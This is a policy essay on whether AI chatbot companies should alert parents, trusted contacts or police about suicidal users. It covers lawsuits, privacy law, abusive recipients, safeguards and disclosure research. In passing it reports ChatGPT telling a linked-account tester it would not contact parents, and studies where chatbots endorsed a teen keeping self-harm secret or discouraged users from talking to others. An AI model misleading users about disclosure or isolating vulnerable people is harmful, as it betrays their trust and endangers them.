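Families have asked for more escalation than companies have introduced. In their 2025 complaint, the Raine family asked the court to order OpenAI to notify parents whenever a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. They also asked for age verification, parental consent and controls, and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods. In November 2025, the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan who died by suicide, asked for mandatory reports to users' emergency contacts.

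OpenAI's features resemble these demands but depend on enrolment and human review. If a court granted the Raines' request as written, ChatGPT would send a message every time a minor expressed suicidal thoughts, with no reviewer to remove false alarms. The Shamblins' request would also be difficult to carry out because many adults have never given ChatGPT an emergency contact.

The main early ruling left open whether companies have to alert anyone. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that most of Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death could proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others. They did not publish the terms, so the settlements set no standard for other companies.

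State attorneys general have also pressed companies outside court. In December 2025, dozens wrote to OpenAI, Meta and other companies, asking them to notify users who had received harmful "sycophantic" or "delusional" answers. These notices would go to the users rather than to a third party.

Lawsuits may also reveal how companies apply their thresholds. On 4 December 2026, The Logic, the Canadian business publication where Osman works, reported that an American judge had ordered the release of ChatGPT records in a case over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If these include the messages that OpenAI reviewed in June 2025, the court can compare them with the company's account of why it did not call the police.

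### When privacy law allows disclosure

A company that decides to alert someone about a user also needs a legal basis. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when services that carry or store messages for the public may disclose their contents. In an emergency, a service may disclose the contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. "Any person" includes the user, so the exception can cover suicide as well as violence. The exception does not require a service to disclose anything.

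The exception covers only messages related to the emergency, which is another reason to begin with a short summary. The exception also fits an immediate threat better than a case like Tumbler Ridge, so a company that wants to report someone who may not act for months might need a different legal basis.

The Act's emergency exception for contents does not cover messages to parents and friends, because it allows disclosure only to government bodies. The Act defines contents broadly enough that even the statement "she discussed suicide" may count. The most obvious alternative is consent. A Trusted Contact user consents when enrolling, while a teenager agrees to link accounts but not to each alert. A company could also argue that it is the intended recipient of messages sent to its own chatbot, since the Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure. It is unclear how far a statute written for email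 and telephone companies applies to chatbots.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, including sharing it. One basis, "legitimate interests", allows a use that is necessary for a reasonable purpose, unless the rights and interests of the person the data is about outweigh that purpose. Another, "vital interests", allows a use that is necessary to protect someone's life, but it is a last resort when the person at risk is not the one the data is about.

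OpenAI cites two legal bases for Trusted Contact in a passage about the contact's data, such as their name, email address and phone number. It relies mainly on legitimate interests, and uses vital interests only in exceptional cases where there is a serious or imminent threat to life or safety.

A user's message about suicidal thoughts probably counts as health data under the GDPR. To process it, the company needs a special ground, such as the user's explicit consent, in addition to legitimate interests. The consent box that users tick when they set up Trusted Contact could provide that consent if it clearly explains what OpenAI will share.

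Police referrals are harder to justify because the user has usually not agreed to them. Vital interests can justify sharing health data without consent only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. An unconscious person clearly meets this test, but a distressed person who is still typing may not. National law can provide other grounds. Britain, for example, allows some uses of health data without consent to safeguard children and adults at risk, including when asking for it would undermine the protection.

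## When the person notified is a source of danger

A company that tells a parent or trusted contact about a suicidal user assumes that this person will help. But the recipient may be the reason the user wants to die, or may use the news against the user. Better detection does not solve this problem, because an alert can be right about the risk of suicide and still go to someone who would harm the user.

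### Parents who abuse a child

In the US government's annual figures on child maltreatment, a parent, acting alone or with someone else, maltreated about nine in ten confirmed victims. Most of these cases involve neglect rather than violence. The share is high partly because many states count only harm by parents and other caregivers. Agencies confirm maltreatment of fewer than ten in every 1,000 children a year, so few parents appear in these figures, although agencies never learn of much of the abuse that occurs.

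Abusive parents will probably receive more than their share of alerts, because abused teenagers are more likely than others to think about suicide. If 50 of every 1,000 linked teenagers were linked to a violent parent, and those 50 were three times as likely as the rest to set off an alert, about one alert in seven would go to a violent parent. With 25 such teenagers, it would be one in 14. These rates are invented, and the real ones depend partly on which families link accounts. An abusive parent may avoid a system that could draw attention to the family, or may welcome one that gives them control over a child's settings.

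One alert that Common Sense Media received in its tests began "We recently detected a prompt from your child". An abusive parent who reads this learns that the child has been writing about her feelings, and may worry about what else she has written. OpenAI will not show the parent the conversation, but the parent can demand the child's phone and look for it there. The parent may punish her for talking, and may also tell relatives and teachers that she is unstable so that nobody believes her if she later reports the abuse.

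If the linked adult is the other parent, the alert may bring help. But that parent may be too frightened of their partner to act, or may mention the alert to the partner without realising the danger.

### Parents hostile to a child's sexuality or gender

A safety notification can lead a parent to discover their child's sexuality or gender identity, even though it mentions neither. A parent who learns that their son has been writing about suicide will naturally ask him why. If the answer is that he is gay and afraid of them, he has to come out or lie. The parent may also find out by searching his phone.

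This affects a large share of the teenagers whom alerts are meant to help. In the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's national school survey, LGBTQ+ students are about three times as likely as their classmates to have seriously considered suicide. They also have good reason to ask a chatbot about their situation, and Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT's advice on coming out generally age-appropriate.

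School monitoring software has already outed some students. In surveys by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, some students said the software had outed them or someone they knew, and LGBTQ+ students said so more often than others. The surveys are good evidence that outing happens but poor evidence of how many students it happens to, because one case in a class of 30 could produce 30 positive answers.

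The design of some monitoring software made outing more likely. Gaggle flagged words such as "gay" and "lesbian" until 2023, when it dropped them after critics said it was singling out LGBTQ+ pupils. The chatbot alerts should out fewer teenagers, because the companies look for signs of danger and do not send parents the text of the chats. But a parent hostile enough to be dangerous is also likely to look for that text.

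### Partners and former partners

An abusive partner does not need technical skill to misuse a feature like Trusted Contact. For a 2018 study, Diana Freed and colleagues spoke to 89 survivors of partner abuse and professionals who help them. They found that abusers mostly used the ordinary features of phones and accounts, often with passwords they already knew or devices they owned. Security designed to keep out strangers does little to stop someone who lives with the user and can insist on seeing the screen.

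Such a partner could pressure someone into naming him as her trusted contact. If she later writes to ChatGPT about suicide, he is the person OpenAI asks to check on her. He could use the notice to argue in a custody dispute that she is an unfit parent, or threaten to have her sent to a psychiatric hospital. He may also guess that she has been writing about him. Because each account can have only one trusted contact, he also takes the place of a sister or friend who might have helped her leave.

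Before human review, ChatGPT warns the user that a notice may follow, which gives some protection to a woman whose trusted contact is a dangerous partner. But OpenAI describes no way for her to reply that he is dangerous and should not be notified. He may also see the warning if he reads her phone.

A contact whom the user chose freely can also become dangerous later. A woman who names her boyfriend in January may have left him by June and forgotten the setting. The notice tells him that she is in distress and that OpenAI is sharing this "so you can reach out to them". This gives him a respectable-sounding reason to turn up at her door, even if she has blocked him everywhere else. If a court has ordered him to stay away, contacting her as the notice suggests would break the order.

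### False parents and estranged ones

An adult who is grooming a teenager could pose as a parent and persuade the teenager to link accounts. The adult would then learn when the teenager was most vulnerable and could be the first to offer comfort. Because a teenager can link to only one adult, the real parent would not receive alerts, though they might discover the existing link if they tried to link their own account.

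The identity checks that OpenAI described to Tech Times UK are meant to prevent this, but confirming an adult's identity does not establish that they are the child's parent. Parents and children may have different surnames and addresses, and a grandmother or foster carer may be the right person to link. A birth certificate or court order would prove the relationship in many families, but fewer parents would enrol if OpenAI asked for one.

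Checking identity documents would not stop a parent whom a court has barred from seeing the child, because they really are a parent. The teenager still has to accept the invitation, but a 13-year-old may do so out of loyalty or because refusing seems unkind.

### Carers and legal guardians

Some adults depend on another person to manage their phone, money, medicines and transport. Trusted Contact requires an adult user to make a choice, but a carer who sets up the account may make it for them. A court-appointed guardian may also believe, rightly or wrongly, that guardianship includes the role of trusted contact.

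An alert can give an abusive carer or guardian more control over the user. A guardian who is taking a man's savings could show a judge the alert as proof that the man still cannot manage his own affairs. A carer could use it to justify taking away the user's phone, which may be their only private way to ask for help. Ringing a helpline is also difficult for someone whose carer is always in the room.

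In 2010, the GAO examined 20 cases in which American guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people in their care, many of them elderly. It could not determine how common such abuse was. Most carers and guardians are honest, and some would be excellent trusted contacts. But the people who most need someone to check on them are often the least free to choose that person.

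### What child safety experts recommended

The practitioners Cha and colleagues interviewed for their August 2026 study mostly wanted chatbots to connect young people with human help. One said chatbots "should be a bridge to humans". Many thought refusing to answer was harmful, because a child who has finally asked for help may conclude that nobody will give it.

The practitioners were much less sure that the human should be a parent. The researchers had based the test conversations partly on documented cases of child abuse and neglect. In one conversation, the child's mother might have been abusing drugs, and a practitioner thought that talking to her could put the child in more danger. Another objected to a reply that told a hungry child to speak to a parent, because the parent's addiction might be the reason the food had run out. A third warned that advising a pregnant teenager to tell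 her parents could be "life-threatening" in some communities.

When a chatbot referred a child to their mother, one practitioner considered the reply potentially very dangerous and another endorsed it. Each practitioner saw only two or three of the 12 scenarios, so the study can't show how often experts would disagree. But a company's reviewers face the same difficulty, since they also read a child's words without having met the family.

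Cha and colleagues recommend sending young people to trusted humans but warn that a guardian who monitors a user could violate their privacy or "even be the perpetrator of harm". Their example is Trusted Contact, which is only for adults. The warning fits linked teenage accounts better, because an adult using Trusted Contact can choose someone outside the family.

The researchers suggest that a chatbot ask about the child's situation instead of guessing, but the wording would need care. One practitioner said that young people often play down what is happening to them and will "run away from" a word such as "abuse" even if it describes their situation. Asking "What would happen if your mum found out?" may therefore reveal more than asking about abuse.

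ChatGPT, by contrast, seems to ask fewer questions than it used to. Common Sense Media found that nearly all its replies to teenagers' crisis messages contained a question before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, but only 13% did afterwards. Its earlier questions were mostly about immediate physical safety, not home, but a chatbot that rarely asks questions is unlikely to find out that a parent is the problem.

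### Two precedents

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would detect sexual images in the Messages app on children's accounts and blur them. If a child aged 12 or under viewed or sent one after being warned that their parents would be told, Apple would alert parents who had turned the alerts on. In an open letter coordinated by the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than 90 organisations objected that Apple had assumed every parent was protective. They feared for children with abusive parents and for LGBTQ+ children in particular.

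Apple dropped the alert before it released the feature in December. The phone still blurred the image and offered the child help, including a way to message an adult they trusted, but the child now decided whether to tell anyone.

OpenAI and Meta could do the same, but the risk would be greater. Keeping quiet about a sexual image may harm a child, but a teenager who keeps quiet about a suicide plan may die within hours. Apple also had to choose one rule for every family, because detection took place on the child's phone and there were no reviewers who could make exceptions. Companies that use human review can treat families differently.

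American medical privacy law offers a model for such cases. Under the privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a parent can usually act for a child and see the child's records. A clinician may refuse to recognize the parent as the child's representative if the clinician reasonably believes that the parent has abused or neglected the child, or that giving the parent this role could endanger the child. The clinician must also judge that refusing is in the child's best interests, but doesn't need proof or a court order. The same exception covers adults with guardians.

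The rule does not normally apply to conversations with a consumer chatbot, and it permits but does not require clinicians to withhold information. But its structure would suit parental alerts well. Most parents would still learn that their child is suicidal, and reviewers could withhold an alert if they reasonably believed the parent was a danger, without having to be certain. Legislators who require companies to notify parents could include the same exception. The main weakness is that reviewers would have to form that belief from text alone.

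### A 15-year-old with a violent parent

A 15-year-old whose account is linked to her father's might tell ChatGPT that he hits her and that she wants to die because of it.

If the software flags the conversation, a reviewer will read it and see both the suicide risk and the violence. But OpenAI's help page mentions no exception for an abusive parent. If the reviewer finds a serious self-harm concern and follows the published process, her father will receive an alert with her name and the subject. ChatGPT warns adults before it alerts their trusted contact, but the page does not describe a similar warning for her. OpenAI may have unpublished instructions for such cases, and a sensible reviewer would surely hesitate, but families and teenagers cannot know how OpenAI would handle them.

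She can do little to protect herself. She could stop the alerts by unlinking her account, but OpenAI would tell her father. She is too young for Trusted Contact, so she cannot choose another adult, such as an aunt, to be notified instead. If she asks ChatGPT whether it will contact her parents, it may say that it won't, as it told one tester on a linked account, and her fear of her father would make her rely on that answer more than other teenagers would.

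In its 2025 launch post, OpenAI said it was working out when to contact police or other emergency services as a fallback, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. A violent father may be easy to reach, so the fallback would apply in this case only if OpenAI treated a dangerous parent the same way as one it could not reach.

Common Sense Media came close to testing an alert to a dangerous parent. One of its invented teenagers, Amara, was a suicidal 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father after her mother's death. Testers posing as her wrote, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." No alert arrived on any of Amara's accounts. The assessment counted the missing alerts as failures without treating hers separately, even though hers would have gone to the father she feared.

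The result does not show that OpenAI checks for abuse, because the other three invented teenagers, whose parents posed no such danger, did not trigger an alert either. A useful test would make the same suicidal disclosures from two long-established accounts, with only one also describing violence by the linked parent. If both parents received an alert, OpenAI would have a serious problem. If only the nonviolent parent did, OpenAI would deserve credit for a safeguard it has not advertised.

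A school counsellor who heard the same story would not call the father. In the United States, the counsellor would have to report the violence to child protection services, and would probably stay with the girl while deciding what else to do. OpenAI can also decline to call the father, although it can't stay with the girl.

### Safeguards and what they cost

#### Reviewers who check for abuse

The easiest improvement is to have reviewers check whether the conversation gives a reason to fear the recipient before they notify anyone. They are already reading the conversation, so this may take only a minute or two.

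Human review will not catch every violent parent. In the earlier example with 50 violent parents, 150 of every 1,100 alerts would go to one of them. If the teenager mentions the violence in 90 of those 150 conversations, reviewers could stop those alerts but would send the other 60. If reviewers also mistook 5% of the remaining 950 conversations for reports of violence, perhaps because a teenager wrote "my dad will kill me" about a school report, about 48 safe parents would not hear that their child was suicidal.

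The seriousness of those 48 errors depends on what the company does instead of alerting a parent. If nobody acts, some of the 48 teenagers could die even though a parent would have helped. Reviewers therefore need somewhere else to send the case.

A company that checks for abuse may also have to act on what it finds. Some American states require everyone, not just teachers and doctors, to report suspected child abuse. It is unclear whether such a law covers a reviewer working in another state or country. A company might be tempted to avoid the question by telling reviewers to look only for self-harm, but then the father would still be alerted.

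#### Another adult or a helpline

OpenAI could ask teenagers, when they link their account to a parent's, to name a second adult to alert when a parent should not be told. Most teenagers could do this easily, and a grandmother or school counsellor could reach them quickly.

The hard part is deciding whether the parent may see or veto the contact a child chooses. If the parent has a veto, an abusive father can insist on his own brother. If the parent doesn't know who the contact is, OpenAI would be telling an adult unknown to the family that a child is in crisis, which is what a groomer would want. The company could limit the choice to people whose jobs involve background checks, such as school counsellors, but they are harder to reach at night and during the holidays, when a child may be at home with the violent parent all day.

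A helpline avoids the problem of choosing an adult, and Cha and colleagues suggest vetted crisis lines and youth charities as alternatives to a guardian. The teenager can also tell a counsellor about the violence, which an alert could never convey safely. But if she does not make contact, nobody outside the company knows that she is in danger. ChatGPT also has to offer the helpline. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT named a hotline in 77% of its replies to suicide and self-harm messages that psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource, down from 88% before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens.

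A children's helpline that deals with abuse every day would suit the 15-year-old better than a general suicide line. She should know before she calls what the counsellor may have to report, because an unexpected visit from child protection services could leave her at home with a father who knows she talked.

If she seems about to attempt suicide, the company should contact emergency services, not just refer her to a helpline. It should tell them about the alleged violence as well as the risk of suicide. Otherwise, officers may discuss the situation with her father at the door, as they would for most 15-year-olds.

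#### Quiet removal

Users cannot remove a trusted contact privately. According to OpenAI's setup guide, the contact receives a brief notification that the user has removed them. OpenAI's page for contacts gives other reasons people can lose the role, such as being too young, but this does little to hide the user's decision if the contact is, for example, her 40-year-old husband.

OpenAI could stop notifying contacts when a user removes them, but ordinary friends would then go on believing that OpenAI would tell them about an emergency. A friend might take the lack of a message as a sign that all was well. OpenAI could reduce this problem by keeping the notification as the default and letting users turn it off when they remove someone. A partner who regularly checks the settings would still notice that his name had gone, so the user may also need an option that leaves the name in place but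 sends no notices. That option would deliberately deceive the contact, which seems justified when the truth could get someone hurt.

Letting every teenager unlink without a parent knowing would have much greater drawbacks. Parents could no longer rely on the alerts, and a suicidal teenager with loving parents could turn the alerts off just before a crisis. A narrower rule would let OpenAI's support staff stop the alerts without telling the parent after a school counsellor, doctor or child protection worker confirmed that the parent was dangerous. This would help only teenagers who had already told such a person, and it might take days. Other teenagers would still need the reviewer's check.

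#### Periodic reconfirmation

OpenAI's setup guide does not mention asking users whether their trusted contact is still the right person. Asking every year would help someone who had forgotten that a former boyfriend was still her contact. It would be less useful to a woman whose partner forced her to enrol, since he could force her to confirm his name again.

OpenAI would also have to decide what to do when users ignore the question. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 users have a contact who has become dangerous, and that 300 don't answer. Removing those 300 users' contacts would protect about six people from a dangerous contact and leave about 294 without a safe one. These numbers are invented, but most users who don't answer will have safe contacts. OpenAI should therefore keep the contact, ask again, and repeat the question in the warning that ChatGPT shows before human review. A user has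 a strong reason to read the question at that point, and OpenAI could let her stop the notice with one tap.

If users could stop a notice, some would stop one that might have saved them. OpenAI could offer those who stop a notice a different recipient or a helpline. That seems a reasonable compromise for adults who have chosen to enrol, since they can already remove the contact altogether.

#### Notices without transcripts

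OpenAI already leaves conversations out of its notices, which is the most valuable protection in the current design. The 15-year-old's father does not learn from the alert that she has accused him of violence, and a hostile parent does not learn that their child is gay.

Limiting the detail in an alert protects some users, but it leaves recipients who want to help with less to go on. Common Sense Media wants alerts to parents to include the time and "additional details about the conversation". Most families would benefit from these details, but for a few they could be disastrous. An abusive parent would learn nearly everything from an alert that mentioned "problems at home", so any added detail should come from a short list that cannot point to the recipient, such as whether the reviewer thinks the danger is immediate.

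Whether the alert should include the time of the conversation is harder to decide. A father who hit his daughter at eight on Friday evening could guess what she was writing about at 8:30. But far more parents need to know the time to help. OpenAI should include it and rely on reviewers to withhold the whole alert when they have reason to think the parent is dangerous, since a violent father could also do harm after an alert that left out the time.

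## Consent, confidentiality and whether users stop confiding

A user may have a kind parent or a loyal friend and still not want that person to know. When a life may be at stake, how much this wish should count is partly a moral question. It also depends on whether people who know about the alerts stop telling chatbots the truth, which is hard to establish.

### For telling, for asking first and for keeping quiet

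The case for telling someone is that a person who survives can forgive a broken confidence, whereas a death is irreversible. Suicidal crises often pass, so a friend who stays with someone through one bad night may save their life. But the people best placed to help often don't know they are needed. *Parents often unaware of adolescents' suicidal thoughts* (Dinh and Ross, 2019) describes a study in which researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania asked more than 5,000 adolescents, and a parent of each, whether the adolescent had ever thought of suicide. Half the parents of those who had were unaware of it. The argument is strongest for minors, because their parents have a duty to protect them and cannot act on a danger they haven't been told about.

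Adults can reply that their thoughts are their own and that they should decide who hears them. They may refuse life-saving medical treatment, so it would be strange if they had no say over whether a sister learns what they typed to a chatbot. They also know which friends would panic or tell the whole family. Very few people who write about suicide go on to die by it, so always telling someone would expose many secrets for each life it protected. People who take this view can still accept alerts that the user has agreed to beforehand, as Trusted Contact users do.

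Another objection to alerts is that talking in confidence keeps people alive. Someone who can share their worst thoughts with a listener who has no power over them may feel less alone, and may eventually tell a friend. An alert ends that confidence for the user concerned and, once word spreads, for others who were thinking of confiding. If the objection is correct, even someone who cares only about saving lives should oppose alerts. It depends on whether confiding saves lives, not on a right to privacy, so it would lose most of its force if the facts were against it.

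### Age, capacity and earlier consent

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is dangerous but might hold, Mill thought the bystander should warn him and let him decide. He made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think clearly.

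Overriding someone's choice for their own good is called paternalism. In On Liberty, Mill argues that a person about to cross a bridge that is dangerous, but not certain to collapse, should be warned rather than stopped, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think clearly. A chatbot company always faces danger rather than certainty, since nobody can predict which user will die, so much depends on how broadly those exceptions apply.

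OpenAI treats users under 18 as minors, a simple but crude cutoff. *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo et al., 2013) discusses when researchers may survey teenagers without a parent's permission. It cites a study in which 14-year-olds handled hypothetical treatment decisions as competently as adults, and notes that a British child under 16 can consent to treatment if mature enough. A 17-year-old therefore has a better claim to be consulted than a 13-year-old, although ChatGPT's parental alerts cover both. But hypothetical decisions made calmly are a poor guide to how a 14-year-old decides in a crisis.

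The child-development and clinical experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) preferred a graduated response to a single rule. A passing mention of suicide might call for suggesting a hotline, while repeated disclosures should be reported to the parents. One expert warned that strict rules could backfire with teenagers. Parents in the same study wanted to be told more, and proposed weekly summaries, risk levels and colour codes for severity. The two groups largely agreed about emergencies but differed over ordinary unhappiness, where the experts leaned towards offering the young person resources.

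Being suicidal does not by itself make an adult incapable of making their own decisions. Some people have lived with the thought for years and can discuss it calmly, while others are drunk, psychotic or panicking and would choose differently later. A reviewer reading text often cannot tell the two groups apart. Doubt about someone's capacity is a good reason to ask them questions and offer help, but a weaker reason to act against their stated wishes, unless they also seem about to hurt themselves.

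Someone may name a trusted contact in January, then beg ChatGPT in June not to tell him. It seems more useful to ask how well the person understood the arrangement when they made it than to argue over whether the January decision should win because they were thinking clearly or the June decision because it is their latest. Someone who has survived one crisis and asks for an alert in the next knows what they are asking for, but someone who ticked a box may not.

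An adult who has named nobody may have read about Trusted Contact and decided against it, or may never have found the setting. OpenAI therefore cannot treat the empty field as either consent or refusal.

### How people answer when the truth has consequences

*Truth and consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003) found that 8% of adolescents aged 12 to 17 reported suicidal thoughts when researchers promised confidentiality, but only 1% did when researchers said they would inform parents, according to a summary by Ruiz-Canela and colleagues. Neither that summary nor a later one in another paper reports whether researchers assigned the wordings at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

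Adults also disclose less when their answers may be passed on, though the drop is smaller. *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) covers 789 members of the US National Guard who were given two questionnaires. They knew that military mental health staff would not see one of them, and that their answers to the other could lead to a referral to those staff. On the private questionnaire, 9.4% reported current suicidal thoughts, compared with 6.0% on the one that could lead to a referral, a fall of about a third.

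The percentages imply that about 46 soldiers admitted such thoughts only in private, and about 18 admitted them only on the questionnaire that could lead to a referral. Fear of referral cannot explain those 18. The questionnaires' different wording or fixed order may also have affected the answers.

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) tested something closer to a conversation than the forms people filled in for the other two studies. The trial randomly assigned 562 students at three Californian high schools to hear a recording of an appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or did not mention it. Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% said they would disclose sensitive information about sexuality, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard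 none.

The promise of confidentiality with exceptions matters most for chatbots, because it is the only one a company with alerts can honestly make. After hearing it, 62% of students said they would return to the doctor, compared with 72% after a promise of complete confidentiality and 53% when confidentiality wasn't mentioned. Admitting the exceptions was therefore less effective than a complete promise, but it appeared to be better than saying nothing. However, the gap between 62% and 53% is small enough to be chance, and the students were judging a doctor they would never meet.

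Alerts may also keep people away altogether. *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services* (2002) reports a survey of 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment for sexually transmitted diseases, if the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives. Eleven percent said they would stop or delay those tests and treatment even though the survey made clear that the notification rule did not apply to such care. They apparently did not trust the exception, and some teenagers may likewise not believe that OpenAI alerts parents only about serious concerns.

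Stated intentions can exaggerate the effect. In a larger survey reported by MDedge, of 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in 33 states, about 60% said their parents already knew they were going there, and most said that under a notification law they would keep using the clinic or switch to over-the-counter contraceptives. Teenagers whose parents already know about their distress similarly have less to lose from an alert.

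People who stay away may be those who most need help. In a national US study of adolescents, boys who had skipped health care because of confidentiality concerns were more likely to have severe depressive symptoms, suicidal thoughts and past suicide attempts, according to NEJM Clinician. A moderate fall in the number of people who confide could therefore leave a large share of serious cases undisclosed.

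### What people are afraid of

Blanchard and Farber's *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020) asked 66 psychotherapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalized against their will. Some expected this even for mild thoughts. Shame mattered less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced.

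All 66 participants had concealed something, so the study cannot show how common concealment is. An earlier survey by the same researchers found that 31% of patients had lied to or misled a therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once (cited in Knapp, 2023, *Shame and Self-Stigma Among Suicidal Patients*).

If people fear hospitalization most, the prospect of a message to a chosen friend should deter fewer of them from confiding than the prospect of a police visit. But many users may not know whether a company would contact the friend or the police. Blanchard and Farber suspect that therapy clients often have exaggerated ideas about what triggers a hospital admission, and chatbot users have had less chance to ask.

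Younger people more often fear that a parent will find out. *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (Fox, Bettis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had received mental health treatment and had a history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Their most common reason for not being honest with a therapist was worry that the therapist would tell their parents.

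The study also covered what happened after therapists told a parent. Among 64 adolescents whose therapists had only ever told a parent without permission, or forced the adolescent to do so, hiding and lying afterwards were most common. Another 155 had therapists who had only ever told a parent with the adolescent's permission or helped the adolescent do it. These adolescents mostly reported no effect on their relationships or symptoms, and many said they became more open in therapy.

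Therapists probably disclose without permission more often when the danger is greater or the family is already in conflict. Either could explain the worse results, so those results don't show that asking first removes the harm. Asking is still worthwhile when there is time, because it takes little effort.

Doubt about confidentiality is only one reason people don't disclose suicidal thoughts. McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022), in *Non-disclosing youth*, surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who, in the past year, had both experienced suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional. Of those who answered, 39% had never told the professional about the thoughts. Doubt about confidentiality was the most common reason, and 66% of the whole sample said guaranteed confidentiality would make them more likely to tell. But 54% said they would be more likely to tell if the professional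 asked. If adding alerts makes users less candid, a company might recover some of that candour by having the chatbot ask about suicide directly.

### What chatbot users want

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most (71%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62%), and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One woman who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease had nobody to look after him if she were hospitalized.

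An alert to a friend does what the 62% were trying to avoid, even if the friend is kind. The company could instead help the user find out whether the friend minds. In the same survey, people whose chatbot had suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional help showed no such link. The suggestion may not have caused the contact, since people with good friends may have mentioned them to the chatbot first.

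The researchers also asked participants to rank six replies to a user who says they are thinking about suicide. Participants were divided on immediately connecting the user to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. The researchers calculated how much each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff over continued conversation. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk.

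The people alerts are meant for are therefore less keen on escalation than people who are likely to approve of it but less likely to need it. Still, the highest-risk group's average score was near zero, which suggests indifference overall rather than opposition. Some people in that group wanted escalation, which is an argument for letting users choose.

### Public anger and actual behaviour

OpenAI's disclosure in August 2025 that it might refer threats against others to the police drew an angry response. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai's article in the magazine Futurism, collected reactions. The novelist John Darnielle mocked the idea that police would help. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about defence lawyers, who often write about crimes. Others expected the reporting to spread beyond its original purpose. Ari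 Cohn, a lawyer at a free speech group, thought critics had brought the policy on themselves by suing OpenAI and demanding guardrails.

These people chose to comment online, so they may not represent users in general, and even those who were furious may have kept using ChatGPT. It kept gaining users over the following year, so the news did not drive people away in large numbers. That growth does not measure whether those who stayed became more guarded about suicide while still using ChatGPT for other things.

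*LLMs for health*, a 2026 experiment on health chatbots, suggests that perceived risk has a modest effect on what users confide. People who saw greater risks in using a chatbot were less willing to disclose personal information to it, but their willingness was more than twice as strongly related to the benefits they expected. The risks were general ones rather than alerts to a parent or the police, so a more specific threat might matter more.

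### Whether confiding in a chatbot protects anyone

Some people tell software things they will not tell a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of those who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a phone interview less than 24 hours later. Some users may disclose such thoughts only to a chatbot.

Three-quarters of the people surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues said their conversations with AI were often or very often helpful, and only 3% said they were often harmful. Among those who said staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very important to them, 61% said AI helped with this often or almost every time.

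Yet 54% had received at least one potentially harmful reply, such as one that encouraged a harmful habit or discouraged them from talking to other people. The share rose to 67% among those who had actively thought of killing themselves and 90% among the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year. The causes are unclear, because people who are more unwell may raise subjects that chatbots handle badly. But the confidentiality argument depends on private conversations being safest for the people in most danger, and those people were more likely to report potentially harmful replies.

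*SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots with simulated teenagers. Without an added prompt about young users, the chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 225 of 435 relevant cases (52%), and in one example a chatbot supported a teenager's wish to keep self-harm secret. When the teenagers turned down help from other people, the rate at which chatbots failed to address the teenagers' emotional dependence on AI rose by 17.6 percentage points without the prompt and 1.6 points with it. So a private conversation may protect a teenager or isolate them further, depending on the product.

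### Why the older findings may not carry over

Patients have usually heard that a therapist may break confidentiality, but many chatbot users don't know that a company may. In interviews for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), some of the 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support wrongly believed that American medical privacy law protected their conversations. Monitoring can't make people hold back if they don't know about it. If neither group of adolescents in Lothen-Kline's study had heard that parents might be told, presumably about 8% of each group would have reported suicidal thoughts.

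This does not justify keeping users unaware of alerts. Their candour would last only until an alert surprised someone, and a friend's story or a news report could then change the behaviour of thousands of people who had never triggered one.

Chatbot users can also switch products far more easily than patients can change therapists. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) used Claude almost exclusively for mental health because of ChatGPT's reputation and Anthropic's better privacy protections. But Anthropic has also reported users to the police, so this person may have chosen based on general reputation, knowing little about how the two companies' escalation policies differ. This single case also doesn't show how many users switch.

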